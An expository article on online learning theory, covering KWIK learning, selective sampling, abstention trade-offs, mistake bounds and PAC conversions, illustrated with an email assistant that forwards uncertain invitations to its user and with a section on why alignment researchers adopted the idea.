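# Learners that ask when unsure: KWIK learning, selective sampling, label-efficient prediction and the imitation of a human

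## What can a learner do when it is unsure?

An online learner is a program that handles cases one at a time and improves as it goes. After answering each case, it may or may not find out the right answer. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves what programs can infer from examples, has mostly studied learners that must always answer. A smaller body of work lets the learner abstain, which researchers write as ⊥ and read as "I don't know". In many versions, abstaining also requests the right answer, often from a person. The work goes by several names, including KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, selective sampling and label-efficient prediction. Much of it bears on how many questions a program must ask before people can leave it to act without them.

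Suppose an assistant answers email for one person, and every message invites her to a meeting. The assistant can accept, decline, or forward the message and let her answer it. She is the demonstrator, and the right answer to any invitation is the one she would have sent. The assistant is an imitator if it tries to send the same answers she would, and it makes a query when it forwards a message to learn her answer.

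### The protocol

In each round, the learner receives an input (an invitation) and outputs accept, decline or ⊥. The framework's rules determine whether it then sees the correct label. *Online Learning* (Sutherland and Hu, 2025), a set of university lecture notes, treats the standard version without ⊥ as a game against a second player, Nature, which supplies both inputs and labels. Unless Nature is limited in some way, it can make every prediction wrong by waiting for the learner to predict and then declaring the opposite label correct.

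The usual limit is a hypothesis class, written H, which is a set of rules that each give an answer for every possible input. One rule for the assistant might be "accept any meeting under 45 minutes", and another might be "accept anything from the finance team". Realizability is the assumption that the demonstrator follows a single rule in H without exception. This is a strong assumption, since a person who accepts on Friday what she turned down on Monday violates it, unless the rules take account of the day. If it holds, the learner can permanently eliminate every rule that disagrees with a label, without ever eliminating the true rule. The remaining rules make up the version space.

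### Random inputs

Theorists also have to assume something about where the inputs come from. In the PAC (probably approximately correct) model, which dates from 1984, the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution that the learner does not know. The learner gets m labeled examples, then chooses a rule and uses it from then on. A class is PAC learnable if, for every accuracy ε and confidence level δ, some finite m ensures, whatever the distribution, that with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases.

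*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the short proof for a finite class in full. A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of messages agrees with m random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). Summing over the class gives a probability of at most |H|·e^(−εm) that some such rule fits all m labels, and this bound falls to δ once m reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. With 1,024 candidate rules and both ε and δ at 5 percent, 199 past invitations are enough, and the assistant may pick any rule that fits them all.

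After those 199 labels, the assistant may still misjudge up to one message in twenty indefinitely, and even that limit holds only while new messages resemble the old ones. There is little reason to expect this of email, because correspondents notice which invitations succeed and write more of them, and the assistant's own replies determine which conversations continue. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) introduced KWIK learning in *Knows What It Knows*. They sought guarantees that do not depend on the distribution of inputs because, in many applications, the learner's behavior affects which inputs it later receives.

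### Adversarial inputs

The cautious alternative is to assume that an adversary chooses every input. The adversary need not exist, because a bound that holds for the worst possible sequence also holds for whatever sequence the assistant's replies produce.

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) measures learners by their mistake bound, the largest number of wrong answers that any sequence of inputs can force. A learner that predicts with an arbitrary rule from the version space might make |H| − 1 mistakes, since each mistake may eliminate only the rule it used. The halving algorithm instead predicts by majority vote of the version space. If the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong and are eliminated. The true rule always remains, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. With 1,024 rules, that is at most 10 mistakes, compared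 with up to 1,023 for the learner that picks an arbitrary rule.

The bound does not restrict when mistakes happen. Littlestone points out that an adversary can repeat a familiar input as often as it likes before presenting a new one. The assistant could handle the same weekly invitation correctly for a year and make its second mistake the day after, so a long run without mistakes does not show that it has finished learning.

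The number of mistakes a learner must make can also be smaller than log₂|H|. Littlestone gives the example of a class in which each rule accepts exactly one possible input and rejects all others. However many rules the class contains, the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake, because it predicts rejection until the demonstrator accepts an input, which identifies the rule. The exact measure of difficulty comes from a tree of inputs. Each input has one branch for each of its two labels, and each branch leads to a further input, down to a fixed depth. If every path from the root down agrees with some rule in H, the adversary can follow the tree and call each prediction wrong while its labels remain consistent with a rule in H. The depth of the deepest such tree is called the Littlestone dimension, a name that Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz gave to Littlestone's quantity in *Agnostic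 Online Learning*. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than this. One algorithm achieves this bound by comparing the rules in the version space that give each label and predicting the label whose rules have the larger Littlestone dimension, so that every mistake lowers the dimension of the version space by at least one.

When inputs are random, the relevant measure is instead the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, which never exceeds log₂|H|.

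A class can have a small VC dimension and an infinite Littlestone dimension. Suppose the demonstrator accepts every meeting shorter than some limit, which can be any real number, and declines the rest. The VC dimension of this class is 1, because a single invitation can go either way but no rule in the class declines a 20-minute meeting and accepts a 50-minute one. With random invitations, 74 labels bring the error under 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. But an adversary who chooses the invitations can force unlimited mistakes. Once the learner knows that 30 minutes is acceptable and 60 is not, the adversary sends an invitation for 45 and calls the learner's prediction wrong, whichever it was. It then bisects the remaining interval and can repeat this forever. Sutherland and Hu use this construction to show that the Littlestone dimension is infinite. If meetings last a whole number of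 minutes up to eight hours, however, only 481 limits are distinguishable and the halving algorithm makes at most 8 mistakes.

Letting a learner abstain can undo some of the harm an adversary does. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) studies a stream of random inputs into which an adversary injects as many others as it likes, all correctly labeled. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if it falls on one of the original random inputs. The learner is never told which inputs were injected. A finite VC dimension is again enough for learning, provided the adversary fixes its injections in advance. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that over T rounds, with VC dimension d, a learner can keep both mistakes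 and counted abstentions to the order of √(dT), and that for some classes no learner can do better on both. Neither result counts abstentions on injected inputs, but a person whose assistant forwards her every one of those messages may still find them a burden.

### Who sees which label

The halving algorithm depends on the learner finding out after each answer whether it was right. Frameworks differ in this feedback more than in any other way, and a guarantee proved under one pattern of feedback may fail under another.

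| When the learner sees the right label | What it means for the email assistant | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | The demonstrator reviews every message, including those the assistant answered | Mistake-bound model; KWIK relaxed to permit some mistakes; abstention with full feedback |
| Only when the learner asks | The demonstrator sees only what the assistant forwards | KWIK; selective sampling; label-efficient prediction; online selective classification; an imitator acting alone |
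| Only when the learner answers | The demonstrator checks sent replies, but nobody returns to messages the assistant set aside | Abstention with censored feedback; apple tasting, where only one of the two answers brings a label |

PAC learning straddles the table, with a label for every example during training and none afterwards.

A learner can plausibly get a label in every round when the correct answer is revealed whatever the learner does. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and soon finds out, because the program evaluates the condition whatever the guess was. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, also assume a label every round, although they motivate abstention by saying that hard cases could be passed to a human. The assumption fits credit card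 fraud, one of their examples, reasonably well, since cardholders tend to dispute charges they did not make, but it fits the inbox badly.

An assistant that works unattended belongs in the second row. It learns the demonstrator's answer when it forwards an invitation, but it gets no feedback when it replies by itself, so it does not find out that it erred. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, describe the same problem in a small device that can either classify an input itself or send it to a more accurate model on a server. Only the server supplies reliable labels, so the device gets no feedback on its own errors. In the mistake-bound model, by contrast, Littlestone noted that the halving bound still holds if the algorithm updates only after mistakes. A demonstrator who complained about every error and otherwise kept quiet would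 therefore provide enough feedback, because silence would mean "correct". The unattended assistant gets no complaint even when it is wrong, so a wrong rule can stay in the version space through any number of wrong replies.

Gangrade and colleagues propose a form of spot check as a remedy. When the surviving rules disagree about an input, their learner abstains with a small probability p and otherwise answers. A rule that keeps erring then makes only about 1/p mistakes, up to a logarithmic factor, before the learner discards it. Over T rounds, this adds roughly pT abstentions. With p at 5 percent and a thousand invitations, the learner forwards about fifty extra messages.

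In selective sampling and label-efficient prediction, the learner predicts every time and decides separately whether to request the label. In KWIK, every prediction must be accurate, and the learner gets labels only by abstaining. The third row, from *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017), reverses this. The learner sees the label only if it predicts, so abstaining gives up the label instead of requesting it.

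In apple tasting, the learner sees the label only after one of its two possible answers. For example, the demonstrator might sit through a meeting and discover that the assistant should have declined it, but never hear of a good invitation that the assistant did decline. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Apple Tasting* that, under realizability, the expected number of mistakes over T rounds stays constant, grows like √T or grows like T, depending on the hypothesis class. The restricted feedback alone accounts for the √T rate, which does not occur when the learner sees a label every round.

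### Why alignment researchers took up the idea

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their operators intend. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted guarantees that would seem extreme in most of machine learning, such as a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. They cited KWIK as a precedent. PAC learning tolerates a small, continuing rate of errors, and a mistake bound permits an error at any time, so neither gives much assurance when a single error could be a catastrophe.

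Their illustration is an old parable about a neural network that the US Army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would notice that the training data fit both rules, "tank type" and "brightness", and would ask about a picture on which the two disagree. A KWIK learner with both rules in its hypothesis class does this. They called the general problem inductive ambiguity identification. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the write-up of a talk on their agenda, singles out this problem for technical treatment and starts with KWIK. Taylor and colleagues also consider what happens if consulting a human becomes the whole objective, so that the system, like the email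 assistant but on a larger scale, aims to do what a trusted person would have done with time to think.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of rules, and that the guarantees held only if the class contained a correct rule.

### Mistakes, queries and assumptions

Guarantees for such an assistant differ in how many mistakes they allow, how many queries they require and what they assume. An assistant can trivially avoid all mistakes by forwarding everything, or all queries by forwarding nothing. The assumptions cover the size or dimension of the class, whether the demonstrator's rule belongs to it (realizability), whether her answers are consistent, where the inputs come from, and which row of the table applies. Ben-David and colleagues showed that without realizability, no finite limit on mistakes is possible.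 They instead bounded the learner's regret, meaning its mistakes minus those of the best rule in the class. The best achievable regret grows roughly with the square root of the product of the Littlestone dimension and the number of rounds.

The halving algorithm does well on the first two measures: with 1,024 rules, it makes at most ten mistakes and no queries. But this mistake bound holds only if one of those rules is exactly right and someone reports every mistake. An assistant handling the inbox alone gets no such reports, so it has to get the same information through queries.

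## What can a learner that may never be wrong learn?

KWIK learning protects an unattended assistant from unreported errors by forbidding all errors, so the remaining goal is to limit the number of abstentions. *Online Learning with Abstention* describes KWIK as the extreme case in which the penalty is finite for each abstention and infinite for each wrong answer. Zhang and Chaudhuri call KWIK the first formal framework for online learning with abstentions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, traces the idea to earlier work, from 1988, on "reliable learning".

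### The definition

In the definition of Li and colleagues, the learner and its environment both know the hypothesis class H and two numbers, ε and δ. The environment picks a true rule h* from H, as an adversary would, and then a run begins. Each round has the same steps:

1. The environment picks an input x, again as an adversary would, and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner outputs either a value or ⊥.
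3. If it outputs a value, that value must lie within ε of the correct one, h*(x). A single value outside this range makes the whole run a failure.
4. If it outputs ⊥, it observes the correct value, or a noisy version of it.

A run of a KWIK learner for H must fail with probability at most δ, and the learner must abstain at most B(ε, δ) times per run. Ideally, the bound B grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H.

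The symbols ε and δ also appear in PAC learning, but ε has a different meaning there. A PAC learner with ε at 5 percent may be completely wrong on one new case in twenty. In KWIK, ε is the error allowed in each answer, such as two minutes in an estimate of how long a meeting will last. If the only answers are accept and decline, ε isn't needed, because each answer is either right or wrong. The failure probability δ matters mainly when labels are noisy, such as when the demonstrator accepts a certain kind of meeting only some of the time. Without noise, the algorithms below never fail, and their bounds contain neither ε nor δ.

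A single bad answer makes a KWIK learner's run a failure, so a small expected number of mistakes is not enough. Li and colleagues point out that the standard algorithms for selective sampling and label-efficient prediction cannot serve as KWIK learners without modification, because they limit mistakes only in expectation.

The learner sees labels only when it abstains. Sayedi and colleagues describe a version in which the label appears every round, but Balsubramani (2015) notes in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that the two versions are consistent because the learner makes no mistakes. Without noise, if a learner answers only when every rule in the version space gives the same answer, seeing the label would eliminate no rule and so teach it nothing. An assistant that works this way therefore learns just as much when no one observes it, as long as its hypothesis class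 contains the demonstrator's rule.

### Known and unknown costs

Li and colleagues motivate the definition with a small navigation task. An agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal through a network with three routes. Each edge of the network has a description of three numbers, each 0 or 1. The cost of crossing an edge is the dot product of its description and a list of weights, w (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The agent knows the map and all the descriptions but not the weights, and it observes an edge's cost by crossing it. It should take routes other than the lowest-cost one as few times as possible.

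The true weights are [1, 2, 0]. Every route includes four edges described by [1, 1, 1], which cost 3 each, and the routes differ only in their other edges.

| Route | Other edges | True cost | Cost if the weights were [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

The agent starts with the middle route because it has the fewest edges. It observes that an edge with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with features [1, 0, 0] costs 1. A standard regression method then finds the weights [1, 1, 1], which fit both observations perfectly. Under those weights the middle route appears to have the lowest total cost, so the agent takes it forever. Its predictions for the edges it crosses are all correct, so it never observes anything that would correct its estimate of the weights.

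A KWIK learner instead works out which costs the observations determine. The description [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so that edge must cost 3 − 1 = 2 under any weights that fit the observations. An edge described by [0, 0, 0] must cost nothing. The learner can therefore be certain that the bottom route costs 14, although the agent has never taken it. But no combination of the observed descriptions gives [0, 0, 1], so that edge could cost anything, and the learner outputs ⊥. The agent provisionally treats the unknown cost as zero. The top route would then cost 12, so the agent tries it. The edge turns out to cost nothing. The agent can now solve for all three weights, and it takes the top route from then on.

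The same reasoning gives a KWIK learner for any linear function of d variables, if there is no noise. The learner stores every input on which it abstained, along with the correct value. If a new input is a linear combination of the stored inputs, the learner answers with the same combination of their values. Otherwise, it abstains and stores the new input and its value. Each stored input is linearly independent of the earlier ones, so there can be at most d of them, and the learner abstains at most d times. In the navigation task, every trip either follows a lowest-cost route or reveals the cost of a description that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, so the agent takes a higher-cost route at most three times.

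Treating unknown edges as having zero cost is the agent's policy, not part of KWIK. The learner only separates known costs from unknown ones. An agent with reason to fear that an unknown edge has a high cost could use the same output to avoid that edge or to ask someone about it.

### Memorization and enumeration

The simplest KWIK algorithm is memorization. The learner answers when it has asked about the same input before and abstains otherwise. This works for any hypothesis class if there are finitely many possible inputs and no noise, and the learner abstains at most once on each input. An email assistant that memorized would answer only invitations identical to earlier ones, so it would do little better than one that forwarded everything.

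The enumeration algorithm keeps a version space, the set of rules in the hypothesis class H that agree with every label seen so far. For each new input, it checks what each of these rules predicts. If they all give the same answer, that answer must be right, because the true rule is among them. If they differ, the learner abstains, sees the label and eliminates every rule that disagrees with it. Each abstention eliminates at least one rule, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. If the version space ever becomes empty, the true rule was never in H.

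Li and colleagues compare the two algorithms using the example of a bar and its regular customers. One regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner does not know who is who and wants to predict, from the group present on a given night, whether a fight will break out. With 10 regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, and memorization may abstain once on each. Enumeration abstains at most 89 times, because there are only 90 ways to choose an instigator and a different person as peacemaker. With 20 regulars, the maximum is 1,048,576 abstentions for memorization and 379 for enumeration.

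Enumeration and the halving algorithm keep the same version space but differ in when they answer. Halving always answers with the label that the majority of the remaining rules predict, whereas enumeration answers only when they all agree. Otherwise it abstains, and the label it then receives may eliminate only one rule. With 1,024 rules, enumeration can abstain 1,023 times, while halving makes at most 10 mistakes.

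Balsubramani points out that storing the version space can also take an exponential amount of memory, and that active learning, the study of learners that request labels, has the same problem. Researchers in that field had independently arrived at the same algorithm. A learner does not always need an explicit list, however. The linear learner's version space contains infinitely many weight vectors, but d stored inputs are enough to determine what they agree on.

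### Answering without having found the rule

Distance in a plane gives another infinite class with a small bound. The true rule is an unknown point, and the learner must give each input's distance from it. Li and colleagues show that three abstentions are enough. Suppose the first input is (0, 0) and the correct distance is 5. The unknown point then lies on a circle of radius 5 around (0, 0). The second input, (6, 0), is also at distance 5 from the unknown point. The circles around the two inputs cross at (3, 4) and (3, −4), so the unknown point must be one of these.

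The learner cannot yet tell which of the two candidates is the unknown point, but it can answer some inputs. Every point on the line through the first two inputs is equally far from both candidates. The point (3, 0), for example, is at distance 4 from each. At (3, 1), however, the distance is either 3 or 5, so the learner abstains for the third time and learns from the label which candidate is correct. In d dimensions, the learner abstains at most d + 1 times.

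An adversary could keep choosing inputs on that line, and the learner would never locate the point. This would do no harm, because the learner would answer all of them correctly. KWIK requires accurate answers on the inputs that arrive, but the learner doesn't have to identify the true rule. The email assistant can therefore keep two theories of the demonstrator for years, as long as no message arrives on which they differ.

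### Combining learners

A designer may know several plausible hypothesis classes without knowing which one contains the true rule. Given a KWIK learner for each of k classes, the union algorithm runs all the learners on every input. If any learner abstains, or if two give different answers, the algorithm abstains and sees the label. It then passes the label to the learners that abstained and permanently removes those that answered wrongly.

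The learners' own abstentions add at most B₁ + … + B_k to the total, where B_i is the bound for class i. Disagreements add at most k − 1, since each one removes a learner and the learner for the right class always stays.

Li and colleagues work through an example with two classes of functions of a single number x. In one class, the output is the distance from x to an unknown point c, and in the other it is a straight line, mx + b. Each class alone has a bound of 2 abstentions. The first two inputs are 2 and 8, and their correct values are 2 and 4. From these, the distance learner infers that c = 4, and the line learner infers that m = 1/3 and b = 4/3. For the input 1, the distance learner predicts 3 and the line learner predicts 5/3. Because the predictions differ, the union algorithm abstains for the third time, receives the correct value, 3, and drops the line learner. Its bound allowed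 up to five abstentions.

Li and colleagues' definition of KWIK learning limits a learner's abstentions even when the true rule lies outside H, although its answers may then be wrong. The union algorithm relies on this limit because the true rule may lie outside the hypothesis class of every learner but one, and any of those learners could stop the combined algorithm from answering if it abstained forever.

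When different rules govern different kinds of input, the input-partition algorithm divides the inputs into separate groups and runs one learner on each. Its bound is the sum of their bounds. If there is noise, each of the k learners must keep its failure probability to δ/k so that the total stays within δ. A similar construction for outputs with several parts learns each part separately and abstains if any part is unknown. Li and colleagues used these combinations to explain existing algorithms in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. One of those algorithms can be described as four levels of KWIK learners.

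Partitioning can lead to many abstentions because what the learner finds out about one group doesn't help it with another. Suppose the demonstrator has a separate limit on meeting length for each correspondent, in whole minutes up to eight hours. There are 481 possible limits, so enumeration may abstain 480 times for each correspondent. With fifty correspondents, the bound is 24,000 abstentions.

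### From KWIK to mistake bounds to PAC

Balsubramani gives a short proof that any KWIK learner can be turned into a mistake-bound learner when the answers are accept and decline. The new learner copies the KWIK learner but guesses whenever the KWIK learner would abstain. All its other answers are correct, so it makes at most B mistakes. It also gets the labels it needs, because a learner in the mistake-bound model sees the label after each guess.

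A mistake-bound learner can be made into a PAC learner. Suppose it makes at most M mistakes and changes its current rule only after a mistake. The designer gives it random labeled examples and stops once a rule has been right on ln((M + 1)/δ)/ε of them in a row. A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs has such a streak with probability at most δ/(M + 1). The learner goes through at most M + 1 rules, so the chance of stopping at a bad one is at most δ. If M is 10 and both ε and δ are 5 percent, the streak is 108 examples long and the total is at most 1,188. For a class of 1,024 rules, 199 examples are enough without the conversion, but the conversion also works for infinite classes that have a mistake bound.

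Neither conversion works in reverse. The table gives the worst case for four classes. A class with finite VC dimension is PAC learnable.

| Hypothesis class | VC dimension | Mistakes | Abstentions in KWIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singletons: each rule accepts one string of n bits | 1 | 1 | 2^n − 1 |
| Conjunctions of n features | n | at most n + 1 | at least on the order of 2^(n/2) |
| Thresholds on 2^n ordered points | 1 | n | 2^n − 1 |
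| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

**Singletons.** Each rule in this class accepts exactly one string of n bits. Littlestone gives it as an example of a class that can be learned with a single mistake, by rejecting every string until corrected. A KWIK learner cannot reject a string it has not seen before, since that string might be the accepted one. Sayedi and colleagues describe an adversary that presents all the rejected strings first, so that each label eliminates only one rule. The learner abstains 2^n − 1 times before it can be sure about a new string, which is 1,048,575 times for strings of 20 bits.

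**Conjunctions.** A conjunction accepts an input only if several conditions all hold, such as "under an hour, from a colleague and not on a Friday". For n yes-or-no features, a mistake-bound learner can start with a rule that requires every feature to be both present and absent. This rule rejects everything, so the learner errs only by rejecting inputs that the demonstrator accepts. After each mistake, it drops the requirements that the accepted input contradicts. The first mistake removes n of the 2n requirements, one for each feature, and every later mistake removes at least one more, so the learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes.

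Li and colleagues state that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions for the same class. One way to get this number is to arrange the features in n/2 pairs and consider only inputs that have exactly one feature from each pair. If the demonstrator's rule requires one particular feature from every pair, it accepts exactly one of the 2^(n/2) possible inputs, which is the singleton problem again. With 20 features, the mistake-bound learner errs at most 21 times, while the KWIK learner may abstain 1,023 times. If rules may also require features to be absent, a single rule can specify all n features. The class then includes every singleton over n bits, and the KWIK learner may abstain 2^n − 1 times.

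If the demonstrator accepts meetings up to some length and there are 2^n possible limits, the halving algorithm makes at most n mistakes. An adversary can show a KWIK learner the longest possible meeting, then shorten it one step at a time. The demonstrator declines each meeting, and each answer eliminates only one limit. Sayedi and colleagues show that enumeration's bound of |H| − 1 is tight for this class of threshold rules. It is also tight for any class in which every set of two or more rules has some input on which exactly one of them differs from all the others.

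The learner abstains this often mostly because an adversary chooses the inputs. If it could choose its own questions, it would start in the middle and halve the range each time, so n questions would be enough. Random inputs help nearly as much. If invitations come independently from one distribution, the learner abstains on the t-th only if it is for the longest acceptable meeting so far or the shortest unacceptable one. This has probability at most 2/t, so the expected number of abstentions over a thousand invitations is at most 14. For singletons, even a learner that chose its own questions could still need 2^n − 1 of them.

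If the limit can be any real number, the bisecting adversary that forces unlimited mistakes also forces unlimited abstentions, although the class is still PAC learnable. This happens because each label reveals too little: "decline" excludes only the limits at or above the length asked about. The unknown point in the plane also comes from an infinite class, but learning it takes only three abstentions because a distance narrows the possibilities to a circle. If the demonstrator answered the first forwarded invitation by stating her limit, the assistant would need no further questions.

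### Limited computing power

If inputs are strings of bits, as on real computers, rather than points on the real line, the gap between PAC and mistake-bound learning closes for a learner with unlimited computing power. A class with VC dimension d over strings of n bits contains at most about 2^(nd) different rules, so the halving algorithm makes at most about nd mistakes. But halving has to consult every rule in the class, which can take exponential time.

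*Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain* (Blum, 1994) showed that the gap reappears when learners must run in polynomial time. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Blum's class is built around an exponentially long sequence of strings. Given one string, a learner can quickly compute any later string and its label, even one very far ahead, but it cannot feasibly compute the label of an earlier string. A PAC learner collects m random examples and keeps the one that comes earliest in the sequence. It can then label every later string, which on average covers about m/(m + 1) of the distribution, or 95 percent with 19 examples.

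An adversary can defeat this method by presenting the sequence in reverse. Every new string then comes before all the strings the learner has seen, so the learner can do little better than guess and is wrong nearly half the time. Letting the learner ask about strings it chooses does not help. A question is useful only if it is about a valid string from earlier in the sequence, and the learner cannot produce one. For anything else, it could have predicted the answer "no".

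Blum calls the class "very non-natural". At the time, every natural class known to be efficiently PAC learnable was also efficiently learnable with a mistake bound. The result therefore proves, under the cryptographic assumption, that a separation is possible, but it does not suggest that separations are common. The separation also applies to KWIK, because an efficient KWIK learner for this class could be turned into an efficient mistake-bound learner by guessing whenever it outputs "I don't know".

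### A demonstrator with one rare habit

Singletons are hard for a KWIK learner because they are rules with rare exceptions. A learner that may make mistakes can follow a default and correct itself when an exception turns up, so it is wrong only on actual exceptions. A KWIK learner must ask about an input whenever any rule in its version space makes that input an exception. A learner that uses enumeration asks even if a thousand rules give "decline" and only one gives "accept", because it doesn't count the rules on each side.

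Suppose the demonstrator always accepts invitations from one former student and declines those from strangers. The assistant knows this rule but not which of 5,000 possible senders is the student. An assistant that declines everything until corrected makes one mistake. A KWIK assistant may forward the first message from each of the 4,999 strangers, and the demonstrator will decline them all, as the first assistant would have done without asking.

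The learner that makes one mistake avoids the 4,999 questions, but it makes that mistake on the former student's first invitation, the only message so far on which imitating the demonstrator differs from declining every stranger. A mistake bound of 1 allows the learner to get an unusual case wrong when it first arises, and how she treats unusual cases may be the part of her judgment that matters. Whether the questions are worth asking depends on how much harm that error would do.

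A demonstrator who has no rare habit may have to answer just as many questions. If the class also includes the plain rule "decline all strangers" and she follows it, the assistant may have to ask about all 5,000 senders before it can rule out an exception. If the class allows any number of exceptions, finding one doesn't help the assistant predict the rest, so it has to ask about every sender whatever her rule is, and enumeration does no better than memorization.

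If the designer left the exceptions out of the class, so that "decline all strangers" was the only rule for such messages, the assistant would never forward one. It would also decline the former student every time without detecting the mistake. To satisfy realizability, the class must be broad enough to contain whatever odd habits the person may have, and a learner that may never be wrong can then need to ask about nearly every case in which such a habit might appear.

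The assistant needs to ask fewer questions if the exceptions share a property it can observe. If the demonstrator treats all her former students alike and the assistant can identify them, one answer covers the whole group, much as the cost of one edge in the navigation task determined the costs of others. When Li and colleagues introduced KWIK, it was an open problem which property of a class determines the number of abstentions. Sayedi and colleagues instead allowed the learner some mistakes. For singletons, allowing just one mistake reduces the number of abstentions from 2^n − 1 to zero.

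## How many questions does a small allowance of mistakes save?

Singletons are unusual because a single mistake identifies the rule. Sayedi and colleagues asked how many abstentions a few mistakes would save in any finite class H. Their learner may make at most k mistakes and tries to abstain as little as possible. An adversary picks the inputs, some rule in H is exactly right, and the learner sees the correct label after every round, including the rounds in which it answered. With k = 0, this is KWIK. When k is at least log₂|H|, the halving algorithm never needs to abstain. They proved that (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions are enough in general.

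### One permitted mistake

Suppose the email assistant starts with 1,000,000 candidate rules and is allowed one mistake. Enumeration abstains even if only one rule gives a different answer from the rest, so it may abstain 999,999 times. Sayedi and colleagues' algorithm counts how many rules give each answer. The assistant gives the majority's answer if the minority has fewer than 1,000 rules (the square root of |H|), and abstains otherwise.

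Each abstention reveals the label and eliminates at least 1,000 wrong rules, so the assistant can abstain at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. If it makes that mistake, the majority was wrong and fewer than 1,000 rules remain. It then switches to enumeration and abstains fewer than 1,000 more times, for a total below 2,000.

For larger k, the threshold starts at |H|^(k/(k+1)), and the learner recalculates it after each mistake. With two permitted mistakes, it starts at 10,000, so the assistant abstains at most 100 times before the first mistake. At most 10,000 rules then remain, with one more mistake permitted. This is the earlier problem with fewer rules, and the assistant abstains at most 200 more times.

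### The egg-dropping puzzle

Sayedi and colleagues recognized this as a well-known puzzle. Someone with a few identical eggs wants to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, and can reuse any egg that doesn't break. With one egg, the only reliable method is to go up one floor at a time, as enumeration does, but with two, the first egg can skip floors.

*The Egg-Drop Numbers* (Boardman, 2004) gives the best schedule for two eggs and 36 floors, which never takes more than 8 drops. The first drop is from floor 8. If the egg breaks, the second egg tests floors 1 to 7 in order. As long as the first egg survives, the next drops are from floors 15, 21, 26, 30, 33, 35 and 36. The steps get shorter because each drop leaves one fewer for the second egg. For equal steps, *Egg Drop Problems* (Cao, Chen and Miller, 2026) proves a bound that comes to 12 drops for 36 floors.

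A broken egg corresponds to a mistake because each leaves few possibilities but uses up a limited supply. A drop that the egg survives corresponds to an abstention. A learner with k permitted mistakes is like a person with k + 1 eggs, because a person with one egg left must try the floors one at a time. Shortening the steps between floors corresponds to lowering the threshold as the rules run out. For one permitted mistake, lowering the threshold this way reduces the bound from 2√|H| to about √(2|H|), or from 2,000 to about 1,414 with a million rules.

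Balsubramani suspected that a fuller analysis of the puzzle would tighten the general bound and left this as an open problem. Zhang and Chaudhuri then proved that a learner can keep its mistakes and abstentions together to the largest t for which C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|, where C(t, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from t. For threshold rules, such as a limit on meeting length, no deterministic learner can guarantee less. With a million rules, the two bounds are:

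| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions (Sayedi and colleagues) | Mistakes plus abstentions (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | 126 | 70 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |
| 9 | 39 | 20 |

The first permitted mistake removes more than 99.8 percent of the worst-case questions, and later ones save far fewer. The halving algorithm never abstains and makes at most 19 mistakes on a million rules. A learner that may make only 9 mistakes has a combined total of 20 mistakes and questions, so it avoids ten possible mistakes by asking roughly eleven questions. In the worst case, each avoided mistake requires at least one question, because the learner could guess instead of abstaining, and the combined total would then be an ordinary mistake bound.

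### Rules with many features

The counting algorithm has to consult every rule, which takes too long if there are exponentially many. Sayedi and colleagues found a fast method for monotone disjunctions, rules that accept any input with at least one of certain features. For example, the demonstrator might accept an invitation if it comes from finance, mentions the budget or includes lunch. With n features there are 2^n such rules, and a learner that never abstains makes at most n mistakes.

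The algorithm sorts features into relevant, irrelevant and undecided, all of which start as undecided. It accepts an invitation that has a relevant feature and declines one whose features are all irrelevant. Both answers are certain to be right. In the remaining cases, it abstains if the invitation has exactly one undecided feature and accepts if it has two or more.

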